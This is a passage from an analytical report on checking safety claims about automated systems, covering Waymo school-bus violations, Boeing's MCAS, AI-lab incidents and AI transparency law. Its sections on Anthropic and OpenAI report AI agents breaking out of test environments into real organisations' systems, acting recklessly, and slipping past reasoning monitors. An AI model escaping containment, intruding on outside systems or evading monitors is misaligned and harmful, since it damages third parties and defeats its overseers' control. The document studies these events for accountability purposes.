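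A tester who had watched Waymo's cars wait for school buses in July would have had little reason to think that new prediction software called for a repeat test. Waymo's cars had also passed 100 million miles that month, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, pointed out that if the failures were new, they would undermine safety claims based on such mileage, because different software had driven those miles. The recall form confirms that this particular fault was new.

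The running total below counts violations by Waymo's cars that the Austin school district recorded in the 2025–26 school year.

| Date | Event | Austin's total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | School starts | 0 |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the August release across most of its fleet | Not published |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traced to the fault | Not published |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | Not published |
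| 5 November | Waymo begins installing a fix and writes to reassure the district | 14 |
| 14 November | Last of the first 19 violations | 19 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix | 19 |
| 1 December | Another violation | 20 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 cars | 20 |
| 11, 12 and 19 December | Three violations | 23 |
| 12 January 2026 | A violation after a remote worker's wrong answer | 24 |
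| 14 January | A violation involving a bus on a special-needs route | 25, if the district counts it |

The first 14 violations and the next five come from Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). The NTSB reported both January incidents. Published totals differ slightly, and Education Week (2026) gave 23 for the period before the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates one December violation to the 13th, but that was a Saturday, and another report gives the 12th.

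The district's lawyers emphasized five violations that came after Waymo's letter of 5 November. They wrote that Waymo had assured them in that letter that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that all of the first 19 violations happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of the five cars may not have had it yet. The five violations show that the reassurance was premature, but they don't show that the new software failed.

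The violation on 1 December is better evidence, because by then every car had the fix. A district police official told FOX Business, in *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*, that the violation showed the changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns". The recall nine days later officially recorded the November fix and made no further change to the cars, so comparing violations before and after the recall doesn't test whether the fix worked.

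Waymo's fix also addressed only one cause of cars illegally passing school buses. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations were not among them. The car that passed a bus on 12 January had stopped correctly and then followed bad advice, which new prediction software could not have prevented. A retest should therefore look for any car passing a stopped school bus, whatever the cause.

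In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for four hours. Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns. The district's transport director said there were two or three more violations afterwards (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The session may have been useful for engineering, but it can't serve as a retest because nobody published a pass mark or a result.

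The district wanted Waymo's cars off the road during school bus hours until the company could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. Koopman asks whether people outside the company should have a say in such decisions. At the least, a company that keeps operating after a failed repair should stop describing the problem as resolved until a retest supports that claim.

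### The cameras on Austin's buses

Most of the public evidence comes from Austin because the school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. None of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo passing illegally. The district reviewed its footage after an incident in Atlanta made the news, according to its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

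The Atlanta incident also prompted NHTSA's investigation. NHTSA's opening summary lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo's own monitoring had picked up the event on 22 September, and in October its engineers studied a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. But Waymo's explanation reached the public only in December, after the district had released its videos. Koopman notes that reports in Atlanta depended on somebody catching a car as it passed a stopped bus.

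### Counting violations without counting buses

Waymo said in December that the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Figures from Austin's school district seem at first to support this. The district recorded 19 violations in the 12.6 weeks to 14 November, or 1.5 a week, and six in the 8.3 weeks from 18 November to 14 January, about half the earlier rate.

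However, the second period included Thanksgiving and Christmas. If the schools were closed for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced about eight violations in the remaining 5.3 weeks. Even at that rate, there would be about a three in ten chance of seeing six or fewer. Austin's count as of mid-January therefore did not show whether Waymo's statement was true.

To work out how often the cars fail, an outsider would need to know how many stopped school buses they met, and total mileage is a poor substitute for that count. Waymo says only that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States" (Shepardson reported the statement in January). With 1.5 violations a week in Austin, the rate would be one in 200 if 300 of those encounters were there, or one in 2,000 if 3,000 were.

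Because of the same gap, outsiders can't determine whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers. Waymo is confident that they are, while Koopman roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. FOX 7 Austin compares Waymo's 24 violations with more than 7,000 by all drivers, or about one in 300. If the two counts cover the same period, whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than average depends on whether they made up more or less than one in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. Waymo has also pointed to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, which is relevant to safety in general but doesn't measure how often its cars illegally pass stopped buses.

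In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars, to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is confidential and that the query is not a finding that the fix failed.

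If NHTSA's count runs into the autumn of 2026, it covers far more school weeks after the fix than before, so most incidents would fall in the later period even if the fix had halved the rate. The filing still establishes that violations continued after the fix, and it suggests that the public list is incomplete. If NHTSA counted all of Austin's first 19 violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, but the table above has only six. NHTSA may not have counted all 19, however, since its summary lists only eight citations from the district.

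Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. This is a much better claim than "improved performance" because outsiders can check it. At the old rate, Waymo would have committed nearly 30 violations in Austin alone during the roughly 19 school weeks between April and early November. If the district's cameras still cover every bus and Waymo still drives in Austin during school hours, a count of zero would be strong evidence of a large improvement there. The district could confirm the count from its own records. In cities without cameras on the buses, a lack of citations is much weaker evidence.

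A proper retest would not take long. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses without a violation would support a claim of fewer than one violation per 1,000 encounters, and Waymo's fleet should meet that many stopped buses in a week or two. Waymo could publish the count for each software release, and school districts with cameras could check part of it.

### The 737 MAX system that grew stronger

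Boeing changed MCAS, a system on its 737 MAX airliner, after assessing the risks of an earlier version. MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft pitched up too far. The earlier version worked only at high speed, required two kinds of sensor to agree, and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft needed help there too. The new version relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so one activation could last about nine seconds instead of two. If the pilot corrected the tail and the sensor reading stayed wrong, MCAS could activate again.

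Official reports published after two MAX aircraft crashed show how unevenly news of the change spread.

| Who | What they knew | Official source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | They knew of the change | Transportation Department's inspector general, 2020 |
| Key FAA certification engineers | They told the inspector general that they had not known | The same report |
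| FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed | They also said they had not known | The same report |
| Boeing's chief technical pilot | In November 2016 he wrote to a colleague as if he had just learned that MCAS worked at low speed, months after he had asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual | House transportation committee, 2020 |
| Most airline pilots | They didn't know that MCAS existed until after the first crash | The same committee |

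The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators similarly concluded that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the new design, and that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with one another. Some people at the FAA therefore knew about the change, but not those who needed to reconsider the approval.

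Boeing had given the risk some thought and assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and quickly counter it. But the NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a failed sensor and all the alarms it would set off at once. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on false sensor readings on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

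An expiry condition would have been easy to write because the limit was a number. It could have read, "This assessment covers tail movements of up to 0.6 degrees, commanded by two kinds of sensor." Anyone who saw the new design would then have seen that the old assessment no longer applied. The condition would also have needed an owner who received every design change and had the authority to reopen the approval.

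### Test environments that were connected to the internet

A check can also be invalid from the start if the system's actual settings differ from the intended ones. Anthropic uses simulated networks to test how well its Claude models can break into computers. Its instructions told the models they had no internet access, but they did have access in environments built by a partner company, Irregular, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four incidents, models gained access to real organisations' systems.

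Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day and found three incidents the next day. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

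The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In its September follow-up, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic says it found the incident in August, while gathering records to give to METR. The first search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious. Preparing to share records with METR led Anthropic to find the missed incident, though METR did not discover it itself.

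Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to misread evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but outsiders should treat any company's account from the first week after an incident as provisional.

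The two things that needed repair require different checks. To check the environment, someone can try to reach a harmless outside address from inside it before each run, and record all traffic at its boundary. If the attempt succeeds, the claim that the environment is sealed is false. Anthropic acknowledges that validating the access paths beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped expose the problem sooner.

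Checking the models is harder. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying this result to real systems because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to records from outside the period when they happened.

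### Incident reports, logs and independent sensors

In both the Austin and Anthropic cases, someone had recorded the forbidden event well before anyone looked for it. How much an outsider can learn after an incident depends on what kind of record exists and who controls it.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who can suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | What someone thinks happened, and why | Events that nobody noticed or had to report | Its author, or an agency that keeps it confidential |
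| Tamper-evident log | What the system detected and did, and which version was running | Anything the developer didn't set it to record | The operator, by switching it off or withholding it |
| Independent sensor | Whether the forbidden event happened | The cause, and anything outside its view | The sensor's owner |

Incident reports depend on what people notice and choose to write down. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and regained control. Indonesian investigators found that the captain told the mechanics in a note that speed and altitude readings disagreed, but left out the stall warning and the unwanted movement of the tail. The flight recorder had captured both, but nobody read it before the aircraft took off again the next morning.

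In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. The operator could still rewrite every later entry, so an outsider should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash, perhaps every night, or the operator could post it in a transparency log. This prevents undetected editing, but the original entries may still be misleading. Anthropic tested monitors that read its models' reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

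Waymo can't switch off the cameras on Austin's buses, but they film only what happens around those buses. A video of a passing car also doesn't show which software was in control or whether a remote worker had given the car advice. The footage and the car's records are therefore most useful together. The footage gives a time and place, and a regulator can then demand the records for that moment. NHTSA did this when it asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation, along with the software version and any involvement of remote staff.

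Comparing the two records also gives an estimate of how many events both have missed. Suppose a district's cameras catch 25 violations, the company's log lists 40 in the same city, and 20 appear in both. The log contains 20 of the 25 that the cameras caught, or 80 per cent. If it is equally good at recording violations that the cameras didn't catch, the true total is about

40 × 25/20 = 50.

The cameras and the log together list 45, so about five violations are in neither. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same events, for example because heavy rain blinds both the bus's camera and the car's sensors. The regulator should collect the company's log before the company sees the district's list, since the company could otherwise add the missing entries and make the estimate worthless.

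## Legal penalties for false claims about a system's limits

An outsider who doubts a developer's claim about its system's limits usually has to find the evidence against it. The law can shift some of that work to the developer by requiring it to have evidence before making the claim, or by making it pay if the claim proves false. Either rule makes the claim more credible because the developer takes a risk by making it.

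### Evidence before advertising

Under the substantiation rule, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim, stated or implied, before they make it. Evidence gathered later doesn't excuse the advertiser, so a company can break the rule with a claim that turns out to be true. A company that writes "tests show" must already have those tests. How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would consider adequate.

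The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) concerns a program that detects AI-written text. Workado advertised an accuracy of over 98 per cent on all types of AI text. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Tests found that it was around 53 per cent accurate on non-academic AI text, little better than chance.

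A customer could have caught the false accuracy claim by testing the detector on 20 texts. A detector that is right 53 per cent of the time gets about nine of them wrong. If its errors were independent, a detector that is right 98 per cent of the time would get nine or more wrong in fewer than one in ten billion such tests.

Under the final order, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates to 28 August 2025, Workado may advertise its detector's accuracy only if it has "competent and reliable evidence", which it must keep. Within a day of making a claim, it must also describe that evidence on the relevant web page, so outsiders can see the basis for the claim. The standard of evidence for AI products is still unsettled, but Crowell & Moring expects sufficient evidence to include information about how the company trained and tested the model (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*,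 2025).

IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, claimed that its technology ensured nobody could trick the system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this claim, and according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the missing evidence was testing. An outsider normally has to find a breach to refute a claim that something cannot happen. Under the substantiation rule, the FTC could challenge the claim for lack of tests, without producing a photo that had fooled the software.

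The company also claimed "zero gender or racial bias", but Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that the FTC found no evidence for this claim either. In tests by a federal laboratory, the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but according to Faegre Drinker, the company used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. The order, final in January 2025, bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to trickery without reliable evidence.

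Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's allegations. Neither order imposed a fine. A company that breaks such an order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, so the serious financial risk starts with a second offence.

### What Cruise left out of its crash report

Federal rules required Cruise to report its 2023 crash to NHTSA. Like the company's misleading video of the crash, the report it filed the next day omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

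In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Cruise was hurt far more by losing its permit to run driverless cars in California, which the state suspended three weeks after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

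The prosecutors had an easier task than someone challenging an advertisement would have, because Cruise had a duty to describe the crash and its own recording showed what its description left out.

### California's law on frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits "frontier developers" from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

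A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Ring's claim about Search Party falls well outside this definition. OpenAI's claim that it can halt a research job within 35 seconds may be covered because it concerns managing loss of control.

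Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they do.

The act exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Google's 2010 denial about payload data may have been sincere, but a court applying such a test would also ask whether anyone had checked the code or the disks first.

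Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and may not exceed $1 million per violation. The act also prohibits smaller frontier developers from misleading the public but sets no fine for them. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while the bill was under discussion, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue.

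### Complaints and lawsuits in 2026

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments. In September, the Midas Project alleged at least three breaches.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the later complaint. In May, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied and that an older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replies that the older framework doesn't assess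 loss of control.

Anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the published documents. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but that would not fully answer the Midas Project's complaint, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their framework assessments, and the results, by the time they release a model. The Midas Project has a serious case, but it can't sue for the penalties itself.

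On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. In July OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The complaint says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

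No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since. This partly answers the charge of recklessness but not the charge of deception, because if OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was false even if other labs face the same challenge.

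*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can be large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The old consumer law may therefore expose a developer to larger penalties than SB 53 does.

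Other plaintiffs are using consumer law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the advocacy group Public Citizen and two others joined, seeks court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Fortune, Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. A claim that a system is "safe" is harder to disprove than a claim that it is under "constant oversight", which is false if an agent ran for a weekend with nobody watching.

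### New York, the EU and federal pre-emption

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 |
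| False statements | Bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about following the framework | Allows lawsuits over false statements | Allows fines for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| Outside evaluation | The developer says how far outsiders took part | No compulsory audit | Signatories commit to it for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
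| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier Californian proposals would have required third-party audits. SB 53 as passed instead requires a large developer to summarise how far it involved outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

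Signatories to the European code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search properly and find nobody suitable. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint experts and demand access, whereas the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI need the companies' consent.

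For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a 3 per cent fine would be $300 million. But the European rule in the table applies to misleading the Commission. False reassurances to the public would mainly fall under ordinary consumer law.

Congress could override the US state laws, and SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. After November's elections, Athena Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Pre-empting state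 laws wouldn't remove the FTC's substantiation rule, which is federal.

### Protection for insiders

An employee may know that a monitor was off for a week, which no outside test would reveal. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior with power over the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what they report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

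The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. The section also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, so it would not have protected whoever leaked the Ring founder's email, even if the email had concerned a catastrophic risk.

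Insiders' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary each year, but the public may see the evidence only if it leads to a lawsuit. EU law goes further by protecting people who go public in some circumstances, for example after the authorities have failed to act on a report.

A confidential tip can still be very useful to an official with subpoena powers. In the OpenAI case, Bonta says his subpoenas produced little beyond public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. An insider could tell him which logs exist and what names to use when requesting them.

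### When a fine deters

Suppose a false reassurance is worth *B* dollars to a company, and the chance that someone detects and proves the falsehood is *p*. A fine of *F* dollars deters a company that cares only about money if

*pF* > *B*.

If a false claim about a system's limits wins a developer a $5 million contract and the chance of getting caught is one in ten, the fine must exceed $50 million to deter it. A single $1 million penalty under SB 53 would be too small even if detection were certain. This calculation leaves out criminal charges and the loss of customers and permits, which can hurt a developer more than the fine, as happened to Cruise.

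Raising the fine doesn't help much if nobody can detect the breach. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, yet the company sold its rigged diesels for years, presumably because the people responsible didn't expect anyone to measure the cars' emissions on the road. Workado's claim was far easier to check, since any customer could test the detector. OpenAI's assurances about its research environment are very hard for outsiders to check, and in July the first warning came from the victim.

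### How "designed to" can escape liability

A fine also requires a statement specific enough to be false. Here are five ways IntelliVision could have described its defence against photos. The first is close to what it claimed, and the other four are invented.

| Wording | What would show it to be false | Who could obtain that |
|---|---|---|
| "Photos cannot fool it" | One photo that does | Anyone with the software |
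| "It rejects 99 per cent of photos" | A test with clearly more failures | Anyone with the software and enough photos |
| "We designed it to reject photos" | Records showing that nobody designed such a feature | Someone with internal documents |
| "We do not intend it to accept photos" | Proof that the makers wanted it to | Perhaps an insider |
| "We take security seriously" | Almost nothing | Nobody, in practice |

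As with Ring's "not designed to", the maker could defend the third wording by calling any failure a defect.

American courts have let companies escape liability when they judged the companies' statements to be aspirational. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, publicly championed the company's ethics code, then resigned after an inquiry found that he had broken it. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because it considered the code aspirational, so Hurd's violation did not make the company's statements about it false.

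A company can use "designed to" to avoid promising perfection, but it may still be liable if the product hardly works. The FTC considers what a reasonable customer would understand from the whole advertisement. "Designed to reject photos" suggests that the system usually does reject them, and the company needs evidence for that. In December 2025, California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", even though Tesla also told drivers to stay attentive.

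### Whether liability makes companies say less

If only definite statements can cost companies money, lawyers will advise them to make fewer. SB 53 gives developers a similar reason to write vague frameworks. As Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, points out in a quote reported by Forlini, developers choose their own rules and only have to follow those. Johnston could make his complaint only because OpenAI wrote specific risk tiers into its framework. A competitor that reads about the complaint might well leave such tiers out of its own.

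The law can require companies to disclose safety information. Cruise, for example, was legally required to report its crash. California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover ten topics in their frameworks and to publish risk summaries with each new frontier model. It also requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

But a company can cover a required topic without saying anything substantive, and the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. An intrusion that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, would generally count only if a model had deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Incident reports also go to the state confidentially, and the public will get only anonymised yearly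 totals.

Mandatory disclosure works better when the law specifies which number to report and how to count it. For example, a law could require a robotaxi company to report how many stopped school buses its fleet met each month and how many it illegally passed. Such rules are also easier to defend in American courts, which give governments more room to compel disclosure of plain facts than of opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to explain how they defined categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring developers to publish how many times their agents left a test environment would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one requiring them to say whether they consider their tests safe.
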